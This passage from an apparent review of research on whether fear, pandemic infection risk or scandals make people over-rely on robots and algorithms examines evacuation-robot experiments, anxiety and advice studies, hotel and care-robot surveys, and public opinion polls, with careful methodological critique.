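In smaller follow-up conditions, the robot failed in other ways. For several volunteers, it stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. For others, it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, such as pointing into a dark room blocked by furniture. Most people who saw it do this did not leave the way they had come in, though some may have waited beside the robot instead of heading for the dark room. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), a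 later account by three of the researchers, counts those who followed the robot together with those who stood by it. The total is 27 of the 29 people who had seen it fail and all 13 of those who had not. Subtracting the 26 people in the main experiment leaves 14 of 16 in the follow-ups. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the only way the researchers found to stop people following the robot was to have it make mistakes during the emergency.

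It is less clear that the 26 people who followed the robot were wrong to do so. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, and the robot pointed them to a real exit. They might reasonably have supposed that an emergency robot had a map of the exits and could know where the back door was, even if it had taken a roundabout route to the meeting room. Wagner and colleagues also consider this possibility, though they report that most participants had noticed the earlier mistake. The dark room is better evidence of over-reliance because the advice looked bad when people had to act on it, but that evidence comes from a handful of volunteers.

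The main experiment was also small, though large enough to show that most people in this situation follow the robot. If one person in five refused to follow a robot that had guided them badly, there would be only about a 5% chance that 13 in a row would follow it. A bigger problem is that everyone followed, so the experiment can't show how much the earlier mistakes mattered or whether frightened participants followed more readily than calm ones.

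Some participants may not have been frightened. Several explained the danger away as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel that they were in immediate danger. Participants also knew that they were in a university study, and the researchers had told them that it was partly a test of the robot's ability to guide people to a room. People who trust experimenters not to send them into a fire take little risk by following the robot. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers suggested some participants might have followed it out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment.

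Some evidence supports the idea that fear leaves less attention for checking. Many participants had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that adrenaline may narrow attention to the single most obvious route. This is plausible, but a robot with flashing lights and waving arms would probably attract attention without any adrenaline. If participants didn't realise that they had a choice, following the robot is also weak evidence of how much they trusted it. When asked, 81% said that following it meant that they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues think people made up this explanation afterwards to fit what they had done.

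Most importantly, the experiment had no calm group, in which the robot would have pointed to the back exit at the end of an ordinary session, with no smoke or alarm. If nearly everyone had followed it then too, fear would not be needed to explain why they followed it in the emergency. Other work that Wagner and colleagues describe makes this plausible. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people threw books into the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when the robot gave the instruction over video. Salem and colleagues found that people carried out a robot's odd requests even after it had made errors. At a university dormitory, 15 people suspected that a robot asking to be let in might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

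### Simulated emergencies

The result surprised the researchers because of what they had seen in simulations. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, online workers had to escape two virtual mazes. Before each maze, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. In one experiment, 106 workers earned up to a dollar extra for getting out quickly. In the other, 129 workers faced an emergency evacuation in which their character would survive only if it got out in time.

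After poor guidance, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53%. When money was at stake, many reported less trust but kept using the robot, and decisions to follow it fell by only 30%. Some explained that a poor guide was better than none. But in the emergency version, decisions to follow the robot fell by 50% after a single failure. Wagner and colleagues also report that people were 15.1% less likely to follow the robot in the first maze when the task was an emergency.

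This is the opposite of what the fear account predicts. The emergency version made people more cautious at first and more responsive to the robot's mistakes, much like the drivers in the simulator who took the wheel more often in heavy rain. The result is weak evidence about fear, because a worker at home whose character may die in a maze is probably not afraid. The two versions also ran as separate experiments with different payments, so the story was not the only difference.

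A later simulation came closer to the staged fire. A robot led the participant to a meeting in a virtual office building, an emergency followed, and the robot offered to lead the way out. Far fewer people accepted if it had taken a roundabout route to the meeting. Wagner reports a further virtual experiment, which also varied whether participants saw a crowd running the other way. The table shows how many followed a robot that offered to lead them all the way to an exit:

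| | No earlier mistake | Earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Crowd running the other way | 45% | Under 12% |

When several robots stood still and pointed the way, no more than 27% of people followed their directions in any condition. So people in virtual emergencies consider a robot's record, but they consider what other people are doing even more. Someone who ignores a robot and runs with the crowd may be relying on the robot too little. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar, 2020) explains that crowds tend to head for the same exit and create deadly choke points there, which robots could relieve by sending even some of the people elsewhere.

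*The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger explains the difference between the simulations and the staged fire, and that people in danger may want to hand responsibility to the robot. That could be right, but nobody measured fear in the corridor, and the staged fire differed from the simulations in other ways. It had a physical robot, which matters if the book-throwing result holds more generally, and there were researchers nearby whom participants may not have wanted to disappoint.

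### Anxiety and advice from other people

The experiments that most directly test the rest of the chain used advice that supposedly came from other people, not machines. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight of them. The researchers made some participants anxious for reasons unrelated to the task, for instance by showing them a film clip of a fatal climbing accident, while others watched a documentary about fish. Participants then estimated things like a stranger's weight or the value of the coins in a jar.

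There is a serious question about how reliable the anxiety paper's results are. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues explain in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that Harvard University placed Francesca Gino, the paper's first author, on leave in 2023 after an 18-month investigation, and asked for the retraction of four articles over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The anxiety paper was not one of the four, but it has an entry in Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. Both co-authors state there that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and that they don't know about the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results, so they cannot check them, though this doesn't show that the results are false.

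As published, the results closely fit the proposed chain. In the first experiment, 47 of 52 anxious participants asked for advice, compared with 36 of 50 calm ones. When those who received advice revised their estimates, the anxious participants moved 0.55 of the way towards it and the calm ones 0.39, on the same scale as in the Osaka forecasting experiment. The advice was within 5% of the true weight, so the anxious group was right to rely on it more.

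A second experiment compared anxiety with anger. Angry participants were more confident than calm ones and followed advice less. If that holds, a shock that mainly causes outrage would make people follow advice less, whereas one that causes fear would make them follow it more.

Another experiment tested whether fear increases the use of advice by lowering confidence or by impairing attention. Anxious participants reported less confidence in their own judgement. They also did worse on the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, which may differ from the colour it spells, so anxiety did seem to interfere with their thinking. However, only the loss of confidence statistically accounted for their greater use of advice. This favours the confidence explanation over the attention one. The link between confidence and use of advice is still a correlation, because the researchers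 changed people's anxiety and not their confidence directly.

For over-reliance, the experiments that varied the adviser or the advice are the most important. Two of them gave the following results for how far participants moved towards the advice:

| What participants knew about the adviser | Calm | Anxious |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimates accurate 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Earlier estimates accurate 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
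| Paid if the participant's estimate is accurate | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Paid more if the participant's estimate is too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

Calm participants gave much less weight to the worse adviser than to the better one, while anxious participants weighted the two almost equally. In another experiment, calm participants discounted estimates that were far too high or far too low, but anxious participants followed them about as much as they followed reasonable ones. Anxious participants failed to distinguish good advice from bad because they gave much more weight to bad advice than calm participants did, and only somewhat more to good advice.

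Even if the data are sound, this finding needs some qualification. "Accurate" meant within 25 cents of the true value of the coins. When 79 other people had estimated the same jars, even their average guess was off by about $2.30. An adviser who came within 25 cents half the time was therefore probably much better at the task than the participants. Given what they had been told, the anxious participants who moved 0.60 of the way towards that adviser were behaving more sensibly than the calm ones who moved 0.11. The anxious participants did fail to distinguish a very good adviser from a good one, but that is a much less serious mistake than trusting a bad one.

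The adviser with a reason to exaggerate is a better example, since participants had a clear warning. But that adviser gave the same estimates as the honest one, so the experiment measured whether people heeded the warning, not whether they followed exaggerated advice. Only the experiment with absurdly high and low estimates tested whether people changed their answers in response to bad advice. In that experiment, the evidence that anxiety increased advice-taking overall was strong, but the evidence that it reduced discernment fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). So did the result for the adviser with a reason to exaggerate (p < 0.07).

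It is also uncertain whether any of this applies to advice from machines. Anxious people might turn to others partly for company or reassurance, a motive that Gino and colleagues mention, and a forecasting program offers little of either. If they seek advice because they have lost confidence, its source should matter less. Gao and Lee's model of automation use, in which people use a machine more when they lose confidence in themselves, would predict the same effect. A direct test would give anxious and calm people the same right and wrong advice, and tell half of each group that it came from a person and half that it came from a program. The anxiety should also come from the situation they are deciding about, as it does in a fire, rather than from a film they saw earlier.

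### Distress during the pandemic

De Melo, Gratch and Krueger (2021), in *Heuristic thinking and altruism toward machines in people impacted by COVID-19*, studied people during a real shock. They proposed that prolonged stress makes people think less carefully and fall back on mental shortcuts, such as treating a machine as if it were a person.

The 186 participants, Americans recruited online, played a dictator game, in which one player divides something and the other has to accept the result. Participants received 12 tickets for a $30 lottery and decided how many to give away, six times to what they believed were other people and six times to computers. All the recipients were in fact computer scripts. Participants also used a short scale that doctors use to screen for post-traumatic stress to rate how often the pandemic had caused them problems such as feeling cut off from others. The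 Cognitive Reflection Test measured their use of mental shortcuts by counting the tempting wrong answers they gave, and a questionnaire measured their faith in technology.

Participants with average distress gave about 44% of their tickets to people and 38% to computers. Those one standard deviation above the average gave about 59% and 57%, so they barely favoured people. The most distressed participants also gave more of the tempting wrong answers and had more faith in technology. De Melo and colleagues conclude that these two differences fully explain why distressed people treated computers more like people.

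Their own figures are less conclusive. The overall effect of distress on the preference for people was −0.480. The tempting wrong answers accounted for −0.116 of this and faith in technology for −0.077, together about 40%. Scores on a scale of loyalty, respect for authority and sanctity accounted for another −0.193, as much as the other two combined, though this estimate was not statistically significant. So a large part of the effect may have come from something other than shortcuts or faith in technology.

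Careless answering could have produced much of the pattern. A participant who clicked at random would give away half of the tickets on average, with no difference between people and computers. The stress scale has six questions with answers from 1 to 5, and a total of 14 or more counts as a positive screen. Random answers would average 18 and reach that threshold about nine times in ten. In the sample, 65.8% screened positive. On the reflection test, the most distressed participants gave more wrong answers other than the tempting ones, as guessing would produce. They also scored higher on faith in technology and on both measures of moral concern, so some of them may have tended to choose high numbers.

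De Melo and colleagues noticed the odd wrong answers and tested whether distraction explained the result, but found no statistically significant evidence that it did. However, they measured distraction with only three puzzles, which would have missed many inattentive participants. They also point out that the most distressed participants were spread across the country in line with COVID-19 deaths. This is only partly reassuring, because states with more people have more deaths and more online workers.

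Even if participants answered carefully, it would be unclear what caused what. The researchers acknowledge that people with less education or money might both suffer more in a pandemic and rely more on shortcuts, without the suffering causing the reliance. Giving lottery tickets to a computer also isn't reliance, because the computer offers no advice and does nothing that can turn out right or wrong. The study may show that distressed people are kinder to machines, but people can be kind to a machine and still check its answers.

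### Asking a chatbot during a disaster

None of these experiments tested what happens when a frightened person asks a chatbot for help. Unlike the volunteers in the corridor, someone asking about wildfire road closures has no robot in front of her and no researcher waiting for her to finish. If the network works and she has time, she can ask again, look for an official warning or ring a neighbour. Her fear might make her accept the first answer or check it repeatedly.

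To find out which, researchers would need to keep the chatbot's answers and judge them against what the emergency services knew at the time, since an answer that was right at noon may be dangerous by two o'clock. They would also need to know what people did next and what else they could have done. If the emergency lines were busy and the official website was down, acting on a chatbot that was right 80% of the time might have been the best choice available. To isolate the effect of fear, researchers would have to compare how often the same people check a chatbot's directions in an emergency and when they are equally rushed but in no danger.

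## Fear of infection: did the pandemic make people prefer machines?

In an epidemic, unlike in a building fire, the person helping you may be part of the danger. A receptionist or a nurse can be excellent at her job and still infect the person she is helping. As at the pharmacy counter, that added risk can make a machine the better choice even though the machine hasn't improved.

The machine has this advantage only if it removes the contact. A customer who uses the pharmacy terminal avoids ten minutes of queueing next to strangers. If the terminal stands beside the queue, she avoids much less, and if she could have phoned the pharmacist, fear of infection gives her no reason to prefer the terminal. The screen may also be contaminated, since every customer before her touched it.

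Whether the added expected harm from infection should change someone's choice also depends on how much harm the machine's mistakes do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot waiter brings the wrong dish 10 percentage points more often than a human waiter, and that a wrong dish does 2 units of harm. Choosing the robot is then justified if it spares the diner more than 0.2 units of expected harm from infection. A surgical robot might make a serious error only 1 percentage point more often than a surgeon, but if that error does 10,000 units of harm, the threshold rises to 100 units. The same fear of infection could reasonably lead people to choose robot waiters but still firmly oppose robot surgeons.

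### Instinct or calculation

Several studies of robots and COVID-19 explain their results by the "behavioural immune system", an idea from the psychologist Mark Schaller. Xiong, Wong and Yang (2021), in *Are we behaviorally immune to COVID-19 through robots?*, describe it as a complement to the body's immune system, which responds only after a germ has got in. The behavioural system works earlier. A person notices a sign of disease, such as a disgusting smell, feels uneasy and keeps away, without having to calculate the risk. Keeping away also means missing opportunities, so the reaction should start only when the surroundings suggest a serious threat. A hotel guest in a region with many infections would then become wary of the staff, but not of a robot, which can't breathe out germs.

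Tian and Luo (2024), in *The Influence of Disease Threats on Preferences for Robot Services*, note that this reaction sometimes makes people recoil from others who pose no threat. That possibility connects the theory to over-reliance. A guest who overreacts in this way might avoid a healthy receptionist behind a glass screen and accept worse service from a machine, much like the pharmacy customer who overestimated the danger of the queue.

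Unfortunately, instinct and calculation predict the same result in most of these experiments. Xiong and colleagues prefer the instinctive explanation, partly because people have too little experience of robots to have learned when to seek them out. Yet their participants read an explicit statement of how risky their destination was, and a perfectly calm traveller could have drawn the same conclusion from it. A better test would present a sign of disease where there is no danger. Hong Kong Polytechnic University (2024) describes research that comes close, on human and robot baristas with and without masks. The investigators suggested that a mask on a human barista could reassure customers, while a mask on a robot might make them anxious. A robot has no breath to filter, so a calculation of infection risk would not explain that anxiety. (A robot in a mask may also just look odd.)

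### Imagined hotels and restaurants

Before the pandemic, most researchers had concluded that people generally preferred human service, according to *Are customers happy with robot service?*. *Preference for robot service or human service in hotels?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reported four experiments with a different result. The researchers ran them online in the United States between May and September 2020, with 113 to 171 participants in each, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University's summary, *Could Robots Breathe New "Life" Into the Tourism Industry?* (2022). Participants imagined planning a visit to a city. They saw pictures of one hotel with human staff and another with robots at the front desk, in the kitchen and carrying luggage, and said which they would prefer. Some received information that made them more aware of the pandemic.

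In all four experiments, participants preferred the robot hotel, and those who felt more at risk preferred it more strongly. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the preference to the health crisis.

A reminder of the pandemic changes perceived risk but not the actual chance of catching the virus. If it leads someone to choose a different hotel, the experiments can't show whether her choice got better or worse, because the reminder might exaggerate a small danger or bring back to mind a real one that she had stopped thinking about. The comparison groups were also living through the pandemic, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of thinking about COVID-19 a little more, which is probably smaller than the effect of the pandemic as a whole.

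Xiong and colleagues had each participant rate one hotel, which makes it possible to see whether opinions of the robots or of the human staff changed. They recruited 225 people through a Chinese survey platform and asked them to imagine travelling to a place with either a high or a low pandemic risk. The hotel there had either its usual staff or only robots. Participants described an interaction they might have, such as checking in, and then rated how well the hotel met their needs. In a second experiment, 254 people imagined a high-risk destination, and the hotel was either an economy hotel or a full-service one. These were the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

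| | Robot staff | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: low-risk destination | 5.67 | 5.74 |
| Experiment 1: high-risk destination | 5.88 | 5.39 |
| Experiment 2: high risk, economy hotel | 5.76 | 5.36 |
| Experiment 2: high risk, full-service hotel | 5.78 | 5.77 |

At a low-risk destination, the robot-staffed and human-staffed hotels scored about the same. At a high-risk one, the robot hotel scored about half a point higher than the human-staffed hotel, or roughly half a standard deviation. Most of that gap seems to come from a worse opinion of human staff, whose hotel scored 0.35 points lower at high risk than at low risk. The robot hotel scored 0.21 points higher at high risk than at low risk, a difference small enough to be chance. This is roughly what one would expect if an epidemic makes human contact less appealing and doesn't change the appeal of robots.

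The second experiment is harder to interpret. Xiong and colleagues suggest that guests trust a full-service hotel to be clean, so the staff don't alarm them. They also suggest that these guests expect a warmth that robots can't provide. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, one about the danger of human contact and the other about its value. The claim that robots help only in economy hotels is also uncertain, because the direct comparison of the two kinds of hotel gave p = 0.088.

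Xiong and colleagues also think robots appeal to people because they restore a sense of control. At the high-risk destination, participants rated their sense of control at 3.87 out of 5 with robots and 3.55 with human staff (p = 0.097). As with confidence in the anxiety experiments, the researchers measured the feeling but didn't change it directly, and people may feel more in control because they already like the sound of a hotel.

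Tian and Luo found the largest effect. They randomly assigned 126 Chinese participants to imagine either that a new respiratory virus, worse than earlier coronaviruses, had appeared where they lived, or that a local hospital had introduced a new treatment for tooth decay. Participants wrote down their feelings, imagined eating in a restaurant, and chose between a human waiter and a robot on a scale from 1 (human) to 8 (robot). The virus group averaged 6.78 and the dental group 4.68, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations.

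The instructions may have produced some of that difference. The researchers told the virus group that the disease spread through droplets and contact and that preventing transmission between humans was crucial. A few minutes later, they asked these participants whether they wanted a human or a robot to serve them, so the participants could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The dental story might also have nudged the other group towards the human waiter, because it praised a method in which surgeons remove decay by hand and don't need electric equipment.

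All of these experiments measured attitudes to a service that participants had only read about or seen in pictures, so nobody had the chance to accept or catch a robot's mistake. A hotel guest who prefers to be checked in by a robot might still go over the bill it prints. The results make it fairly likely that fear of infection can make a robot more appealing, at least when people imagine using one, but they provide no evidence about whether frightened people check its work less.

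### Opinion polls in 2018 and 2020

If fear of infection makes robots more appealing in general, public support for them should have risen during the pandemic. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, tested this with a design they had registered in advance. They put the same questions to a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in autumn 2018 and to 1,000 different adults in autumn 2020. Respondents rated their support for four technologies on a scale from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive):

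| | Somewhat or very supportive, 2018 | Somewhat or very supportive, 2020 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 47.7% | 49.9% | 2.35 to 2.41 |
| Autonomous surgery | 45.3% | 38.1% | 2.48 to 2.37 |
| Autonomous weapons | 40.7% | 31% | 2.20 to 2.03 |
| Autonomous cyber defence | 57.6% | 47.3% | 2.56 to 2.36 |

Elsewhere in the paper, support for cyber defence falls from 59% to 48%, which makes little difference. Support rose only for self-driving cars, and the rise was not statistically significant. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that the pandemic did not increase support for most of these technologies.

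The one exception was in 2020, when respondents with a friend or relative who had died of COVID-19 rated autonomous surgery 2.51 on average, compared with 2.35 for everyone else. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for income, education and other characteristics. They suggest that these respondents knew more about hospitals during the pandemic and wanted to protect health workers or themselves.

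The bereaved respondents' average of 2.51 in 2020 was almost the same as the 2018 average for all respondents, 2.48, while the average for other respondents in 2020 was lower. These figures therefore don't show that support rose among the bereaved. Nobody asked the bereaved respondents for their views in 2018, and they may already have differed from other people before the pandemic, for instance because they had larger families or more friends who worked in hospitals.

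The main comparison has the same problem. It uses two surveys of different people, two years apart, which can show that opinion differed but can't separate the effect of the pandemic from everything else that happened in between. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the technologies didn't change in any way the public would have noticed, and that self-driving car crashes were in the news both before and after 2018. That is reasonable, but the public mood could have changed for other reasons. Democrats and Republicans supported self-driving cars about equally in 2018, but by 2020 Democrats were significantly more supportive, which fear of infection alone doesn't explain.

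The finding of no significant increase for cars is also uncertain. With samples of this size, the measured rise of 2.2 points is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 7, so the pandemic could have had a modest effect that did not reach statistical significance.

Cyber defence can serve as a rough control for other changes in opinion. Horowitz and colleagues point out that software defending a network protects nobody from infection. Support for it still fell by more than 10 points, presumably for reasons unrelated to avoiding other people. If those reasons reduced support for all four technologies equally, the pandemic could have raised support for the other three even where their total support stayed level or fell. Relative to cyber defence, support rose by 12.5 points for cars, about 3 for surgery and less than 1 for weapons.

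Horowitz and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it depends on a strong assumption. Opinions about cyber defence might have fallen for unrelated reasons, such as news about hacking, in which case we can learn little from them about cars. Still, a simple comparison of the two years settles little, because the raw figures suggest that the pandemic didn't improve opinions of self-driving cars, but adding an assumption that is hard to test produces a large gain.

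The question about cars was unlikely to show much effect for a more basic reason. In the 2020 sample, 87% of respondents had a driving licence and only about 40% had used a ride-hailing app before the pandemic. Someone who normally drives alone has no human contact in the car to avoid, so fear of infection gives her no reason to want a self-driving one, even if it might make her want a robot receptionist.

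Other studies that compared attitudes before and during the pandemic were more favourable to robots, though their results varied. *Technology acceptance before and after COVID-19* compares 247 Chinese hotel guests surveyed before the outbreak with 601 surveyed after it began. The later group accepted robots more readily. They gave more weight to whether the robots were useful and less to whether they were easy to use or resembled people. Like the American surveys, this study compares two dates and so has the same weakness, but it was about hotel robots, which do replace contact with people.

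*Affective Attitudes Toward Robots at Work* surveyed the same 830 people in Finland four times, once before the pandemic and three times during it. This gives better evidence of change than comparing separate samples. Participants felt more positive during the pandemic about robots as tools at work and as colleagues, but a single earlier survey can't show whether their attitudes were already improving. Their experience of robots also increased over the same period, and those whose experience grew became more positive. Familiarity could therefore explain part of the change, whether or not fear of infection also contributed.

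In contrast, *Consumers and service robots* found that some attitudes got worse. The young consumers it studied had generally been more positive about robots that seemed to have less power than the person using them, but they became more negative about these robots during the pandemic. So the pandemic didn't improve attitudes toward all service robots, even though these were the robots most likely to benefit from fear of human contact.

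### Care by a robot

Nursing home residents can't easily keep their distance from whoever washes them, so fear of infection should matter a great deal. *Contagious humans* (Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues, 2024) reports an online study of 1,273 Americans from June 2020. Participants imagined that they unexpectedly needed care and had to move into a home. Half read that a human caregiver looked after their ward, and half read that a robot did. They then rated, from 0 to 6, how comfortable they would feel with the caregiver helping them wash, and with the caregiver bringing them a glass of water and encouraging them to drink.

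On average, participants felt more comfortable with the human, at 4.40 against 3.71 for the robot. They also rated how worried they were about catching a viral disease from human caregivers. More worried participants were more comfortable with the robot, and Schönmann and colleagues conclude that among people with a strong fear of infection the gap disappeared. Their regression results make it possible to calculate the comfort it predicts for people at the two ends of the worry scale:

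| | Not at all worried | As worried as the scale allows |
|---|---|---|
| Washing, human caregiver | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Washing, robot | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Drinking, human caregiver | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Drinking, robot | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The most worried people were about equally comfortable with either caregiver for washing. They still slightly preferred the human for drinking, though much less strongly than unworried people did.

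Among worried participants, the gap in comfort between human and robot caregivers narrowed almost entirely because they were more comfortable with the robot. Their comfort with human caregivers hardly fell when the task was washing and rose when it was drinking, which is surprising if fear works by making human contact less attractive. In Xiong and colleagues' hotel study, by contrast, most of the change was in the ratings of human staff.

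Schönmann and colleagues suggest that people already have so many beliefs about human caregivers that a new danger doesn't change their overall opinion of them, whereas their opinion of robots is easier to change. Another possibility is that people who imagined a robot washing them compared it with the nurse it would replace, so the robot would look better the more dangerous the nurse seemed.

The researchers did not assign worry at random, so the link between worry and comfort with the robot may have another cause. People who are more relaxed about robots may find it easier to admit that a human caregiver worries them. When the researchers took general attitudes to robots into account, the link weakened by about 45% for washing and 25% for drinking, but it did not disappear. That makes an effect of fear more plausible, but Schönmann and colleagues say that confirming it would take an experiment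 in which some participants learn of a contagious threat and others do not.

The imaginary robot in the study could provide the same level of care as a person, so a worried participant could choose it without accepting worse care. Schönmann and colleagues note that no such robot existed and that residents often couldn't use the available ones without human help. A frightened resident would therefore have found it difficult to avoid people by relying on a robot.

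Some people may have wanted robots because the pandemic had left them with too little human contact, which is almost the opposite reason to fear of infection. *Social Companion Robots to Reduce Isolation* (2020) reports two studies, within eight months of each other, in which people whose lives had changed because of COVID-19 said that their attitude to companion robots and their interest in buying one had changed too. However, the participants were describing changes in themselves, and people do not always remember accurately what they used to think. Their answers are also evidence of a warmer attitude rather than of reliance, as is the generosity to computers among people distressed by the pandemic.

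### Leaders who follow an algorithm

An epidemic can also make other people's opinions of machines matter more. A manager might find an algorithm useful and still avoid it because she expects her staff to think less of her for using it. Taguchi, Tanaka and colleagues (2022), in *Second-order trust in algorithms*, tested whether a pandemic makes this problem worse. In a preregistered experiment in February 2022, they asked American full-time workers to imagine a supervisor who chose a business strategy on the advice of either a person or an "intelligent agent" (an AI system). The business operated either in stable conditions or during the COVID-19 pandemic. 1,011 participants remained in the analysis.

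Participants rated two kinds of trust in the supervisor, one based on seeming competent and dependable and the other on an emotional bond. The pandemic did not significantly change how the choice of adviser affected the first kind (p = 0.725). Taguchi and colleagues report that using an algorithm reduced emotional trust more in the pandemic, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.072) and the effect accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation.

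The more detailed estimates also suggest that using the algorithm did little harm. In the pandemic, emotional trust rose by 0.171 points for supervisors who listened to a person and fell by a negligible 0.049 points for those who listened to the AI. If the result is real, staff came to trust leaders who consulted a person somewhat more in the crisis, rather than turning against those who consulted an algorithm.

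The analysis also left out people who failed checks on whether they had paid attention and understood the scenario. The group with a human adviser and stable conditions kept about 79% of its planned 350 participants, while each of the other three kept 69% to 71%. Removing more people from some groups than from others can undo the comparability that random assignment creates, and the effect is small enough that this could matter.

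This experiment concerns how a pandemic makes a business's future less certain, not the risk of infection, since the supervisor's human adviser posed no danger to anyone in the story. Amid that uncertainty, staff may want to see a person taking charge. A manager who chose human advice for this reason might be using a worse adviser to keep her team's goodwill, much as the students in the consultant experiment may have wanted advice that was easier to defend.

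### Hotel desks and operating theatres

The hotel experiments and the American surveys are compatible if fear of infection makes people prefer machines only in a narrow set of situations. The effect should be strongest where the machine replaces close contact and its mistakes do little harm. A robot that carries luggage meets both conditions, but a robot surgeon meets neither very well, because the patient still has to enter a hospital full of people and could die from a mistake. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have put people off in-person healthcare altogether, including surgery by a machine.

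The two sets of studies also measured different things. Kim and colleagues asked people to choose a hotel for one imaginary trip, so a participant could avoid the risk of infection by choosing the robots. Horowitz and colleagues asked whether people supported the adoption of a technology. Without contradicting herself, a respondent might welcome a robot receptionist during an outbreak and still oppose replacing receptionists with robots in the long term, perhaps because she worries about jobs.

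Finally, an experiment that makes half its participants think about infection can detect a small influence that a national survey would miss. When people answer a survey about weapons or cars, infection may not be among the first things they think of. A half-point difference in how people rate an imaginary hotel, immediately after reading about a dangerous destination, is consistent with no visible change in public opinion.

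### After the pandemic

If people prefer machines because human contact is dangerous, that preference should weaken as the danger passes. Kim and colleagues predicted that customers would remember the threat after the crisis, but warned that those who no longer felt anxious might go back to preferring human service. They advised hotels to market robots to customers who felt particularly threatened.

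The limited evidence suggests that the preference for robots fades when the risk of infection falls. Xiong and colleagues' participants had no preference for robots at a low-risk destination, although that is an imperfect preview of life after the pandemic. Tian and Luo's dental group, who were not asked to imagine a new virus, were close to indifferent, averaging 4.68 on a scale with a midpoint of 4.5. *Research on the Frontier and Prospect of Service Robots*, a review of work on tourism and hospitality, cites some studies which found that consumers were more positive about robot service only when the risk of transmission was high.

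This evidence is indirect. The two experiments questioned each participant only once, so they can't show whether anyone's preference faded. Horowitz and colleagues proposed repeating their survey once the pandemic had receded, which would at least show whether the falls in support were temporary.

The attitude might also last for a better reason than lingering fear. Some people tried a robot only to avoid other people and found that it worked. If they still use one, that experience may be the reason, as the Finnish link between experience and positive attitudes would suggest. Others may still avoid receptionists out of habit, long after the infection risk stopped justifying it. Both groups would say in a survey that they prefer the robot, but only the second would be making a mistake that began with the pandemic.

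## Scandals that lower trust in human decision-makers

Suppose a newspaper reports that a drug company has been paying pharmacists to recommend its products. Talking to a pharmacist is as safe as before, unlike in an epidemic, but her advice now looks less trustworthy. The automated terminal beside the counter looks better by comparison, although nobody has learned anything about its error rate.

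Whether customers should switch depends on how common the bribes are. Suppose a bribed pharmacist gives bad advice 30% of the time, compared with the earlier error rates of 5% for an honest pharmacist and 8% for the terminal. If one pharmacist in 50 takes bribes and customers can't tell which, the average error rate is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 5.5%, so they should still ask the pharmacist. The terminal becomes the better choice only if more than 12% of pharmacists take bribes. News reports seldom include this percentage. They describe the guilty pharmacists and not the honest ones, so readers could easily overestimate how common bribery is. But readers may also have been too trusting before, in which case the scandal corrects a mistake and switching may be sensible.

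### No motive to cheat

The people who build or buy the terminal's software can take bribes or do favours for relatives, even if a customer reasons correctly that the terminal itself has no motive to cheat. If the drug company also supplied the terminal's database, the terminal might push the company's products more consistently than any bribed pharmacist. Ethical Systems' *It’s Time to Take “Corrupt AI” Seriously* similarly argues that digital government services leave officials less room for corrupt decisions, but that replacing officials with AI creates new risks, partly because people behave more corruptly when they are less likely to get caught.

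News about bribes should raise the customer's estimate of the pharmacist's error rate and leave her estimate for the terminal at 8%. If she also concludes that the terminal is accurate and fair, and lowers her estimate of its error rate, she over-trusts it. A terminal can be inaccurate or unfair even if everyone who worked on it is honest. An honest company can sell a terminal with an outdated list of medicines, and if it tested the terminal mainly on young adults, it may not know that the terminal makes more mistakes with older customers' prescriptions.

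### Biased managers and impartial software

*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) tested whether bias in human decision-makers makes people prefer AI. In the first of three online studies, 118 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human resources manager made the decision and one where an AI program did. On average, they rated the AI procedure as more impartial, at 4.18 on a scale from −10 (the human) to +10 (the AI). Even so, 76.7% wanted the human to decide about them. They also thought the human would give them a better chance of getting the job, and one explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

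People can believe a machine is more impartial and still not want it to judge them, as earlier research also suggests. *Ruled by robots* (2024), a study of who should make decisions about redistribution, reports that people generally see algorithmic decisions as more objective but are particularly averse to algorithms in moral matters.

In the second study, 369 people chose between a human and a program for decisions about hiring, lay-offs, university admission and loans. The human always favoured people with certain demographic characteristics. Some participants read that they had these characteristics, some that they didn't, and others that they might or might not:

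| Direction of the human's bias | Chose the human | Chose the program |
|---|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |
| Unknown | 37% | 63% |

Claudy and colleagues conclude that the preference for human decision-makers reverses when people have human bias in mind. However, they asked participants which procedure they would prefer if they wanted to get the job or the loan. Anyone who wants a loan has an obvious reason to avoid an officer who is biased against her, whether or not she cares about impartiality. The 37% who turned down an officer biased in their favour are more interesting, because some of them may have valued a fair procedure for its own sake, though others may have expected to do well on merit anyway.

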